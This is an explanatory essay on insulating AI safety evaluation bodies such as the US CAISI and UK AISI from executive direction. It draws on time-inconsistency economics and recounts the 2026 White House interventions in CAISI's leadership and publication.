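# Insulating AI safety decisions and evaluation bodies from executive direction

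## What does it mean to insulate an AI safety decision from executive direction?

An AI safety decision is insulated from executive direction when law or practice prevents a president, a minister or a company's chief executive from ordering the outcome. These decisions concern the most capable AI models, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies (the frontier developers) train and sell. Some of these models can carry out cyberattacks, and governments worry that they could help someone build a biological weapon. So somebody has to find out what each new model can do, and somebody has to decide what to do about it.

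Since 2023 governments have kept specialist staff to test AI models for dangerous capabilities or failures of safeguards. A body that does this testing is an evaluator, whether or not it can act on what it finds. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the government's technology department. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. The administration renamed it CAISSI in autumn 2026, but the older name is still more familiar.

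Executive direction is an order, or pressure short of an order, from a head of government, a minister or their staff that decides what an official does. Inside a company, it comes from the chief executive. A call from a minister's office asking for a finding to be removed from a report is executive direction. A legislature that trims an evaluator's budget along with everyone else's is engaged in ordinary politics, because the cut decides nothing about any model. Insulation makes executive direction harder, slower or more visible, but rarely impossible. Many designs deliberately let elected leaders override the body's decision, usually in the open and at some political cost.

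### Four decisions, and who makes them

Discussions of "AI oversight" often conflate four decisions that different people make under different laws: testing a model, publishing the result, restricting release, and stopping training.

In the United States, CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), added another voluntary arrangement, under which a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" after consulting White House and other officials, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's summary, *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*. UK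 AISI also tests by agreement. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, and it lets the European Commission run its own evaluations through its AI Office. Developers everywhere test their own models, and where no law compels access, they also decide how much outsiders see. The Associated Press, in a story that La Nación ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, noted that the large companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

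Publication is a separate matter. CAISI released its assessments until June 2026, when administration officials told it to stop while they implemented the new order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. UK AISI and its parent department choose what to release, since no statute obliges them to release anything. Confidentiality rules cover much of what the European Commission learns from developers. Companies publish "system cards", which describe a model's tests and risks, and they choose the contents beyond the minimum that some laws, such as California's, now require. UK AISI's findings often reach the public through these cards. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent cards list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI.

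Developers decide whether to release a model unless a government has the power to intervene. The United States requires no federal licence for release. Order 14409 does not authorise one, as a legal commentary on Mondaq stressed, though the commentary also suggested that developers might find the voluntary scheme hard to refuse in practice. Even so, the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, in 2026. Britain has no statute on frontier models, so no minister or regulator there has a statutory power written specifically to control their release. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

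Stopping a training run is the safety decision least covered by law. Neither Congress nor the British Parliament has passed an AI statute that lets an official halt one, and European remedies are designed mainly for models on the market. In practice, the developer's management decides, under a safety framework that the company wrote and can change.

Testing and publishing produce information, but restricting release and stopping training require compulsion, which takes a legal power or ownership of the computers. An evaluator can therefore be completely free of interference and still change nothing. Transformer concluded that nobody in the federal government or at the developers is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. Measures of an agency's independence often include the scope of its powers, but *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012), a statistical study of 87 regulators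 in Western Europe, treats independence and scope of powers as separate features.

### The channels of control and the devices against them

A leader can demand a particular answer from an official body or get it by other means. The table lists each method and the safeguards that obstruct it.

| Channel of executive direction | Devices that obstruct it |
|---|---|
| Appointment: choosing a head who already agrees | Approval by the legislature; required qualifications; staggered terms, so that no leader fills every seat at once |
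| Removal: dismissing the head, forcing a resignation, declining to reappoint | Removal protection; long fixed terms that cannot be renewed; a board in place of a single head |
| Orders: telling the body what to find or do | Statutory delegation to a named official; review by courts |
| Budget: cutting or threatening funds | Own funding, from fees or from money voted for several years |
| Staffing: blocking hires, moving or dismissing experts | The body's own control of personnel; civil-service protection |
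| Control of publication: delaying, editing or withholding reports | A legal duty to publish by a set date; a right to report straight to the legislature |
| Reorganisation: merging or moving the body, changing whom it reports to | A statute that fixes the body's existence, place and reporting line |
| Shifting the decision: giving the matter to someone else | Statutory delegation that makes the body's power exclusive; court review of whoever decides instead |

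Removal gets the most attention because a threat to an official's job can influence his decisions without any written instructions. Under at-will removal, a leader can dismiss an official at any time without giving a reason. Removal protection, or for-cause protection, limits dismissal to stated causes; the standard American wording is "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". But it does not protect an official who wants a second term from being refused one. Hanretty and Koop found few clear cases of outright dismissal in Europe, since most agency heads "tend to jump before they are pushed". By far the largest group of political replacements came when a term ended and the government declined to renew it. Britain's Labour government did this to the head of the Office of Fair Trading, who, according to some press accounts at the time, had refused politically inspired demands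 for inquiries.

A leader who wants to control a five-member board has to persuade or replace three members, and staggered terms usually force the leader to wait. This protection fails when a government can replace the whole board, as the new Greek government did at the country's financial markets regulator after the March 2004 election.

Statutory delegation is a law that gives a power or duty to a named official or body rather than to the head of government. If the law says that the director shall decide, a leader who dislikes the decision has to persuade or replace the director, and a court can review whether the director applied the criteria in the statute. American lawyers disagree about how far a president may step in and make the decision instead. A duty to publish is a weaker protection, but outsiders can see when a body breaches it by staying silent. A body funded by fees from the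 firms it oversees no longer has to please the treasury, though it may have to consider the firms' wishes. CAISI has no such security. It receives $10 million a year from Congress and has a loan of another $10 million, which Transformer described as split across two years.

Reorganising a body or giving its work to somebody else is harder to block, because the leader can do either without removing the protected official. In October 2026 CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials there. A for-cause clause for CAISI's director would not have prevented that, or stopped the president from giving the threshold decision in Order 14409 to the NSA. Only a statute that specifies where the body sits and gives it sole authority over the matter would obstruct such changes.

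American lawyers long classed agencies as "independent" if their heads had removal protection and "executive" if not. Datla and Revesz (2013), in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, checked the founding statutes for seven features, including removal protection, fixed tenure, multi-member structure, partisan balance and the right to go to court without the Justice Department. No feature, not even removal protection, appeared in every agency called independent, and many agencies called executive had some of these features. Datla and Revesz concluded that agencies lie along a spectrum. Selin (2015), in *What Makes an Agency Independent?*, also treated independence as a matter of degree and estimated it from 50 structural features of 321 federal agencies.

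Datla and Revesz concluded from their survey that the president may do anything with an agency that his constitutional powers allow, unless Congress has forbidden it by statute. Whether or not this rule is the right reading of the Constitution, it is useful for judging how insulated an agency is. The Associated Press called CAISI "an independent division of the Commerce Department", but Transformer reported that no statute sets out its responsibilities. That puts it close to the least insulated end of the spectrum, with almost no legal barrier to a president directing it. It is a separate question how much protection Congress could now give the leaders of such a body after the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the dismissal of a federal trade commissioner.

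### Independence on paper and independence in practice

All the devices in the table provide formal independence, meaning independence as written in law. Hanretty and Koop define actual independence as the degree to which an agency makes its day-to-day decisions without threats or inducements from politicians, and without considering what politicians would like.

Legal and actual independence can differ in either direction. Governments may ignore a protective clause that they find tiresome, or they may leave their own powers unused. Drafters in Commonwealth countries typically give ministers broad discretion that they do not expect ministers to use regularly. An agency can also gain independence in practice through its reputation and allies. UK AISI may be an example. Like CAISI, it has no regulatory powers, but in Transformer's judgement it has more influence across its government than CAISI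 does.

Hanretty and Koop tried to measure whether agencies' formal independence in law affects their actual independence. To measure actual independence, they collected the careers of 321 chief executives at their 87 agencies, in 17 countries. For each agency, they calculated how quickly its heads turned over and what share of changes of government brought a new head within six months. They standardised the two numbers, averaged them and subtracted the result from one, so a high score means that heads tend to stay in their posts, including when governments change. To measure formal independence, they scored the statutes on items such as length of term, grounds for dismissal and control of staff. They then ran a regression that allowed for differences between countries, including the rule of law and the number of parties or institutions whose consent a government needs before it can act.

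Formal independence modestly predicted actual independence. An increase of one standard deviation in legal protection was associated with an increase of about 0.2 on the study's scale of actual independence, roughly a quarter of the standard deviation among agencies. A comparable increase in the rule of law was associated with about twice that increase. By the study's calculations, making the Greek markets regulator as independent as its German counterpart would require Greece to match Norway's rule of law and also give the regulator one of the strongest statutes in the sample.

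Even the modest effect is a little fragile. The raw correlation between law and practice was only 0.03, close to zero, and the link appears only after controlling for the other factors. When the researchers widened the window after a change of government from six months to nine or twelve, the effect of formal independence just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also acknowledge a deeper problem, which is that a head who keeps his job for 15 years may be either independent or obedient. They found no sign of subservience among the 26 longest-serving heads, but a count of departures cannot detect an official who does as he is told.

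In *The independence of regulatory authorities*, Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) used a richer measure of independence in practice than Hanretty and Koop, but studied only 16 regulators. They found a positive relationship between formal independence and independence in practice, but it was too weak to distinguish from chance. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, and Sweden's was less so. They concluded that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. I doubt the two studies conflict much, since a sample of 16 could easily miss an effect as small as the one Hanretty and Koop found.

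### Independence from government and independence from industry

An evaluator has to be independent from more than one party. In *Designing Agency Independence*, a review of Rachel Barkow's work for the online journal Jotwell, Metzger (2011) observed that how to build an independent agency depends on what it should be independent from. Barkow argued that lawmakers have often created independent agencies more out of fear of capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, than out of fear of the president. She found that removal limits, boards and partisan balance help against capture but are often not enough.

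Gilardi and Maggetti score an agency's relationship with politicians separately from its relationship with the firms it regulates. The measures for politicians include partisan nominations and influence over the agency's budget. For firms, they look at whether the agency has enough money and adequate organisation to do its job, and at its board members' professional activities. Both lists also include the "revolving door", the movement of people between the agency and politics or the regulated industry.

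Independence from industry is unusually hard for AI evaluators to secure, because developers own the models being tested. Even a director with a ten-year term and a guaranteed budget needs OpenAI or Anthropic to provide the model. A legal right of access would help with this, but protection from removal does not.

Pressure from the executive and pressure from industry can overlap. Critics interviewed by the Associated Press feared that closer White House control could lead to findings being altered or muted in deference to the tech industry, in which case industry would capture the evaluator through executive direction. In June the pressure seemed to run the other way. OpenAI and other companies talked to officials about preserving CAISI's power, according to the Hindustan Times report. A developer may have good reasons to prefer a technically skilled civilian tester to a security agency,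 but its support is not evidence that the tester is independent of it.

### Heads of government and chief executives

The word "executive" covers the leaders of both countries and companies. Both face much the same temptation to override an inconvenient finding, but the law treats them differently. An American president's authority comes from Article II of the Constitution, so a statute that limits his control of an official can itself be unconstitutional. In Britain, by contrast, Parliament can restrict the prime minister and other ministers by ordinary legislation. In both countries, people affected by an official decision can often ask a court whether the official acted lawfully.

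A chief executive gets power from a board of directors, which can usually dismiss him. Insulation inside a company therefore comes from its charter, contracts, board committees and laws that protect whistleblowers. Courts are generally reluctant to second-guess a business decision made in good faith. No constitutional rule prevents a board from giving its head of safety a fixed term and final authority over releases, but the board can also take both away unless the charter or an outside law prevents it.

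## Why take a safety decision away from elected leaders?

Safety decisions can go wrong even under an elected leader who is clever, honest and concerned only with the public good. The leader promises to be strict with companies, but when the time comes to act, relenting does less damage than enforcing the rules. The companies expect this and ignore the promise. Economists developed this argument for taxes and inflation in the 1970s and 1980s, and it is still the best theoretical case for insulating these decisions.

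### Time inconsistency

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist it is worth paying for dams to protect them. The government can announce that it will never build the dams, but people know it will change its mind when there are families to protect. So they build anyway, and the army's engineers then build the dams. A law against building on the plain would have avoided the expense.

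This is called time inconsistency. The best plan includes a later step that will no longer look best when the time comes to take it. People make early choices based on what they expect the government to do later, and the best plan takes account of how the later policy affects those choices. But by the time the government sets that policy, the early choices have already been made, so a government that picks the best policy from that point on ignores the effect. Kydland and Prescott stressed that the cause is not short-sightedness, since such a government may weigh the entire future correctly. They recommended rules that are simple enough for everyone to notice a breach and slow to change "in all but emergency situations". For example, Congress could pass monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years.

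A government might keep its promises in order to protect its reputation. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) calculates how far that would work for inflation. In the model, the government dislikes inflation but benefits when inflation is higher than people expected, because the surprise raises employment and reduces the real value of public debt. Its loss in each period is aπ²/2 − b(π − πᵉ), where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and a and b are the weights on the two effects. Taking expectations as given, the government chooses inflation of b/a. People work this out and expect b/a, so the government gets no benefit from surprise and its loss is b²/2a. Under a binding rule of zero inflation, the loss would be zero.

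If people believe the government will follow the zero-inflation rule, however, it can gain b²/2a by breaking the rule. If people then disbelieve the government for one period as punishment, it loses the same amount a period later, so a government that discounts the future at all will cheat. Barro and Gordon concluded that reputation can support some rules but generally not the ideal one, and that it works worst when the government cares little about the future.

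In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) instead considered appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. People believe this "conservative" delegate's promises because the delegate isn't tempted to break them. But the delegate responds badly to large economic shocks and lets employment swing too much. Rogoff therefore found that the ideal delegate puts a "large, but finite" weight on inflation.

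### A worked example

The same problem can arise with AI. Suppose a developer can build safeguards into a model during training at a cost of 10, in arbitrary units. The safeguards cut the expected harm to the public from 20 to 2. If the government blocks the release, the developer loses 30, and for simplicity we assume this is also society's total loss.

Suppose society loses 12 from a model with safeguards (10 to pay for the safeguards and 2 in expected harm) and 20 from a model without them. The government therefore announces that it will block any model that lacks safeguards. A developer then finishes a model without them. Society would now lose 30 if the government blocked the model and 20 if it was released, so a public-spirited government allows the release. The developer expected this, so it skipped the safeguards and saved 10. Other developers reason the same way, so none of them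 pays for safeguards and society loses 20 on every model.

Now suppose a statute gives the decision to a delegate who counts harm double. The delegate blocks a model without safeguards because its harm of 20 counts as 40, which exceeds the 30 lost by blocking it. With safeguards, the harm counts as only 4, so the delegate releases the model. Developers therefore pay 10 for safeguards rather than lose 30. Society bears 12 (10 for safeguards and 2 in remaining harm) instead of 20, even though the delegate gives harm more weight than society thinks it should have.

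Any weight between 1.5 and 15 would work. A delegate with a weight below 1.5 relents just as the government does, while one with a weight above 15 blocks even safeguarded models, so developers have no reason to pay for safeguards. In monetary policy, Hughes Hallett and Proske (2018) used Rogoff's framework to estimate that the best central banker is almost twice as averse to inflation as society would have chosen. They also found that countries with more volatile output do better with a less inflation-averse central banker. If the costs of blocking AI models are similarly volatile, that is a reason not to choose the strictest delegate.

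An evaluator that could only test and report wouldn't solve the problem in this example. The government would learn that the expected harm was 20 and would still prefer to release the model. The evaluator's report would change the outcome only if the government would lose more than 10 in votes or credibility by releasing a model after a published warning.

### The costly override

Suppose one developer's safeguards fail, so its model has the full expected harm of 20. At the same time, a wave of cyberattacks makes the model unusually useful for repairing software, which raises society's loss from blocking it to 35. The delegate counts the harm as 40, so it still blocks the model. Society is 15 worse off than if the delegate had released it.

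Blocking such a model also leaves society worse off in ordinary times, by 10, but the government has to accept that loss for developers to believe its threat. Accepting the extra loss in a shock achieves very little, because a developer that expects to be let off only in a shock will still pay for safeguards as long as it thinks the chance of a shock is below two-thirds.

Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, drew on a solution she had published in 1992. The government keeps the power to overrule or dismiss the delegate, but suffers political damage if it uses that power. In the AI example, an override saves society 10 in ordinary times and 15 in the shock. If the political damage is between 10 and 15, the government will override the delegate only in the shock.

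| Cost of an override to the government | Ordinary times | Shock | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | Government overrides | Government overrides | They expect this and skip safeguards |
| Between 10 and 15 | Block stands | Government overrides | They pay for safeguards, if shocks are rare enough |
| Above 15 | Block stands | Block stands, at an unnecessary loss of 15 | They pay for safeguards |

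In Lohmann's own version, the government never overrides the central banker, who foresees an override and gives way just far enough to avoid it. An AI safety delegate would likewise release the model in the shock without waiting for the government to step in. A record without overrides is therefore hard to interpret. If the government can override too easily, the delegate will give way every time, and there will be no overrides then either.

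The same override would also restrain a fanatical delegate. If the delegate blocked a safeguarded model, the government could spare society a loss of 28 by overruling the decision, well above the loss of 15 from using the override. The override would not help against capture. A delegate who had grown close to the developers would release unsafeguarded models, and the government, facing the same choice of 20 against 30, would not want to stop this.

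Lohmann uses the term "audiences" for people who notice when a leader breaks a commitment and can punish him politically for it. Voters can do the most damage, but they can't easily tell a justified breach from an unjustified one. Specialists can, but there are too few of them to swing an election. Germany's Bundesbank had both audiences, as well as the regional governments, which appointed most of its council and were protective of that power. The bank regularly missed its annual money-supply target, and when it did, it explained why to an expert audience that accepted the reasons.

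An AI evaluator has a much smaller audience than a central bank, mostly researchers, security officials and the technology press. A statute could enlarge it by requiring the president or minister to sign any override and send the reasons to the legislature. But nobody could set the penalty for an override precisely enough to land between 10 and 15, and Lohmann warned that copying a successful institution's formal rules doesn't reproduce its audiences. When Rogoff first submitted his paper, referees objected that a government could revoke a central bank's independence at any time. In a later recollection, Rogoff answered that friction and barriers to interference may be enough.

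### What the example assumes

The example depends on several assumptions, some of them doubtful. The most important is that developers can't add safeguards later. If they could fix a finished model for 10, the government could hold the model back until they did, and everyone would believe the threat because carrying it out would leave society better off. Developers can often add filters on a model's answers in this way. The argument is stronger for protections that developers must have in place early, such as security against theft during training, and for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies.

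The developer in the example also bears none of the harm. If the law made the developer pay for more than 10 of the 18 units of harm that safeguards prevent, it would install them without any threat. The developer also has no foreign competitor. If customers could buy an equally dangerous model elsewhere, blocking this one would prevent much less than 20 units of harm.

Everyone in the example faces the choice only once, but in reality it recurs. A government that relents today saves 10, but if developers never believe it again, society bears an extra 8 in every later round. A government would hold firm if it gave each round at least 56% of the weight of the one before, but a leader about to leave office might give later rounds less weight than that. The Commerce Department blocked two Anthropic models in 2026, so governments don't always relent, with or without a delegate.

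Finally, the delegate has legal authority to block a release, which CAISI and UK AISI lack.

### Voters and successors

The leader described so far cares only about the public good, but elections may also tempt leaders to neglect prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared votes across 3,141 American counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with the federal disaster money each county received. It controlled for disaster damage, the incumbent party's previous vote, lasting differences between counties and national swings. The president's party gained votes where it had spent more on disaster relief, but it gained no detectable votes from spending on preparedness.

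Healy and Malhotra nevertheless estimated that an average dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run, though they cautioned that the next project might be worth less than the average past one. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness. They suggest, among other possible explanations, that voters can't see the damage that a precaution prevented but can easily see a relief payment. A president who holds back a dangerous AI model has a similar problem, because the developer and its customers complain at once and nobody credits him with preventing an attack.

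But voters may care about prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69% would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% would do the reverse. Ballot measures to fund prevention also passed as often as other measures. Respondents give up nothing by favouring prevention in a survey, so their answers don't refute the county results. But both sets of results could be right if voters rarely hear about prevention, as Gilens and colleagues suggest. If so, publishing an evaluator's findings could partly correct elected leaders' incentives while leaving the decision with them.

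The political scientist Terry Moe gave a less flattering explanation, that a party in power insulates the agencies it creates because it knows its opponents will one day inherit them. It writes in protections that make an agency hard to redirect, even if they also make the agency work less well. Giandomenico Majone, a scholar of European regulation, saw insulation more favourably, as a way for governments to make long-term commitments that people will believe. He argued that a government delegating for this purpose should choose someone whose preferences differ from its own, like Rogoff's central banker, whereas a government delegating only to save time or obtain expertise wants someone who shares its aims.

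It can be hard to tell Majone's motive from Moe's by reading a statute. A ten-year term for an AI safety director might reassure developers and the public that the rules will last, or it might keep the last government's appointee in office after voters have rejected that government's policy, and it could easily do both.

### The democratic objection

The simplest objection to insulation is that it gives power over an important technology to people voters didn't choose and can't remove. The economic theory is weakest against this objection. Kydland and Prescott assumed that society has an agreed objective that doesn't change, and the problem they described arises when a government with that objective abandons its own best plan. A new government that relaxes AI rules because it won an election promising to do so has a different objective, so the theory gives no reason to stop it.

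Their idea of a delay suggests a compromise in which the legislature decides how strict the rules should be and the delegate applies them to particular models. Voters would still control the policy, because a new majority could loosen the rules, though only for models that developers had not yet begun to train. A developer with a finished, unsafeguarded model would gain nothing from the change, so it would have no reason to skip safeguards in the hope that politicians would loosen the rules.

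Elena Kagan, who had worked in Bill Clinton's White House and later joined the Supreme Court, made a fuller case for political control in her 2001 article *Presidential Administration*. She argued that presidential direction makes government more accountable, because the public knows whom to credit or blame, and more effective, because a president can coordinate agencies and push them to act. Coordination matters a great deal in AI policy because a decision to block a model might affect defence, trade and cybersecurity. A delegate chosen for being averse to harm may give too little weight to all three.

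Kagan's accountability argument, however, works only if the public can see that the president intervened. It supports a signed override much better than a phone call to an evaluator. It is also more persuasive for the decision to release a model than for findings about what the model can do, because a president may have good reasons to accept a risk but has no democratic mandate to change a test result.

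Lohmann thought institutions don't have to choose between accountability and independence. In her view, a good institution is partly transparent, disclosing different things to different audiences. That seems right for AI testing, where the public needs to know the conclusion but publishing the full method might help an attacker. But it doesn't satisfy voters who dislike the conclusion and want to be able to dismiss someone over it.

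### Disputed values and missing measures

Expertise can't settle how much harm is worth accepting. Testers may be able to estimate how much a model would help someone attack a hospital's computers, but they have no special authority to decide how much of that risk the public should accept in exchange for better software or faster medical research. In the example, this judgement is implicit in the numbers 20 and 30, and the delegate's double weight adds another.

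A delegate who solves a commitment problem may also hold values that many people would reject. Chang (2022), in *Should Central Banks Have an Inequality Objective?*, extended the standard inflation theory to a society with richer and poorer people. He found that society could offset the bias towards inflation by choosing a central banker who is less egalitarian than itself and gives extra weight to richer people. An egalitarian might accept this reasoning and still oppose the appointment. An AI safety official with an exaggerated fear of harm would draw the same objection from the people who stood to gain most from a model the official blocked. A legislature that wants such a delegate ought to say openly how much extra caution it is asking for.

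Inflation, at least, is published as a number, so a legislature can set a target, see whether the central bank hits it, and rely less on the central banker's temperament. *Optimal Inflation Targets, \`Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* showed that under some conditions a well-chosen target does better than a conservative central banker, because it removes the inflation bias without distorting the response to shocks. Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues also used inflation targeting as the benchmark in *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, where they found that a central bank's inability to commit does large damage.

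Nobody can observe whether an AI model's expected harm was 20 or 2, and a year without a disaster is consistent with either. An outsider who sees a delegate block a model can't easily tell whether the delegate gave the risk a sensible weight or an absurd one. If the delegate approves the model, the outsider can't easily tell whether the delegate was captured or had good evidence that the model was safe. Specialists may disagree too, which makes the audience that is supposed to judge an override less able to do so.

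For now, a legislature could more easily commit to procedures than to a level of risk. Outsiders can check whether a developer gave the evaluator access before release, whether the evaluator finished its tests, and whether it published the result by a set date. Rules requiring these steps would let anyone see a breach, as Kydland and Prescott wanted, but a developer could comply with them all and still release a dangerous model.

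## How has the White House directed the US government's AI evaluator?

No law requires CAISI to exist or sets a deadline for it to publish results. In 2026, White House officials reportedly changed who ran it, what it could publish and whom it answered to, and they did not need consent from Congress or a court. Much of the evidence for how they did this comes from anonymous sources.

### A body without a statute

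The Commerce Department set up CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 on President Joe Biden's instructions, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Because a presidential instruction created the institute, the next president could have closed it with another. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on powerful AI models after he returned to office in 2025, as Mint's *A Peter Thiel protégé is leading Trump's AI strategy against China* noted, but he kept the institute.

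In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the evaluator CAISI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said then that national security had served as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that the old standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI continued testing and kept the relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic that it had built under Biden. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on model alignment. Transformer reported that CAISI's technical staff are reputed to be among the best in Washington.

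CAISI has few staff and about $15 million this year, including half of its loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government computing. UK AISI has more than three times as many staff and almost six times the money.

### What happened in 2026

The table sets out the year's events in order, with the channel of control and the kind of evidence behind each account.

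| When | Event | Channel | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Collin Burns loses the directorship within days | Removal and appointment | Commerce confirmed his replacement; unnamed people said the White House forced him out |
| May | A notice of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI disappears from the web | Control of publication | Anyone could see that it had gone; unnamed people said White House officials ordered it |
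| June | CAISI stops publishing model assessments | Control of publication | Unnamed people |
| July | Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigns | None shown | Commerce confirmed the resignation but gave no reason |
| Autumn | CAISI becomes CAISSI | Reorganisation, in name only | A published executive order on terminology |
| October | Trump creates the Super Intelligence Force | Possibly shifting the decision | Trump's own announcement |
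| October | The administration plans to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House | Reorganisation | An unnamed White House official |
| November | Press reports say that CAISI officials have an informal reporting line to a White House office | Reorganisation and orders | Two unnamed former officials |

### Two directors in three months

Burns had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply-chain risk. On 23 April the Commerce Department announced that Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, would direct CAISI instead of Burns.

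A Commerce official told Mitchell that the department had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still joining, but the Washington Post's unnamed sources said that he had started work on the Monday and that the White House pushed him out on the Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), which summarised the Post's report, added that his time at Anthropic worried officials and that some senior White House figures had not known about his selection in advance. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, wrote that the Anthropic connection was obviously the reason, but he was inferring this and did not claim to have witnessed the decision.

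The two versions disagree about whether Burns had properly started, but they are compatible on the more important question of who decided, because a department can change direction on White House orders. If Commerce's version is right, a for-cause clause might not have helped Burns, since he may not yet have held the protected post.

A government could reasonably keep a recent Anthropic employee from judging Anthropic's models, because he might favor his former colleagues. But Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and the press accounts mention no concern about that.

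Fall resigned after three months, and a Commerce spokesman confirmed his resignation to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on 20 July. When he left, others in the government were making decisions that CAISI might have expected to influence. CAISI had been only marginally involved when Commerce imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in June. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a scheme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, and NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted that CAISI was not a named participant. Fall may have resigned over any of this or for private reasons, and nobody has shown that the White House forced him out.

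Commerce then made Arvind Raman acting director of CAISI, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). Raman was already the director of NIST, which had announced his confirmation two weeks earlier (NIST, 2026). CAISI still had no permanent director in November. An acting director who also runs NIST has less time to argue with the White House than a full-time director would.

### The halt to publication

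In May CAISI announced that it would work with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, but the notice soon disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. White House officials told CAISI to take it down while they finished the executive order on frontier models, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. Transformer's sources said that CAISI was testing models as it always had, so the agreements themselves may well have survived.

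Trump signed that order, number 14409, on 2 June, and the following week the Journal reported the halt to CAISI's assessments. It named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinated cybersecurity policy from the White House, as one of the officials who had told CAISI to stop. Its sources, again unnamed, also said that some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence because they thought the order set up a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing.

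One piece of evidence from that month is a published document, a White House national-security memorandum whose section on AI threats mentioned security officials but not CAISI. The omission fits the account of a civilian evaluator losing influence to security agencies, but it does not prove that Cairncross gave the order.

The halt's stated purpose was to give officials time to implement the order, so it should have been temporary. Five months later, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that CAISI had still not resumed publishing. The halt may not have covered everything. NDTV mentioned that CAISI had published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, without saying when.

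Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press, which did not say who asked or what answer they got. In Lohmann's terms, the White House had so far faced very little penalty for silencing the evaluator. Researchers and AI companies were the most likely to notice, but they could not make the evaluator publish again. Congress could impose a larger penalty after January, when the Democrats take control.

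The reports describe an order to keep CAISI's findings from the public. Nobody has documented a case of CAISI's findings being altered, as critics fear. But the order makes altered findings harder to discover, because outsiders can no longer compare what CAISI concluded with what the government did.

The halt does not look like an attempt to protect the developers either. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more in model evaluations, whereas David Sacks, an investor and White House adviser, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's role. An official who wanted stricter scrutiny of AI seems to have stopped the government's main civilian tester from publishing.

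### A new name and a new force

On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Pentagon later renamed its AI office too, as ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reported, so there is no reason to think the order singled out the evaluator. But the order applied only to non-statutory documents, so a name Congress had written into law would probably have survived.

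The same day, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord in which the companies agreed to work with independent auditors. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The administration has not said how it will monitor the accord. Logan Koepke, of the civil-rights nonprofit Upturn, asked the Associated Press what government testing was for if the companies were also hiring their own evaluators.

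Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy and keep America ahead in AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* quoted Trump's post, which named three other leaders:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
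- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce

*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also listed Bessent and Vice President JD Vance as members. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, who was then Susie Wiles.

The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to deliver a report, which would be due around the start of February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), the Force must examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what role the federal government should play. It must also examine how people report AI-related hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better with its existing powers.

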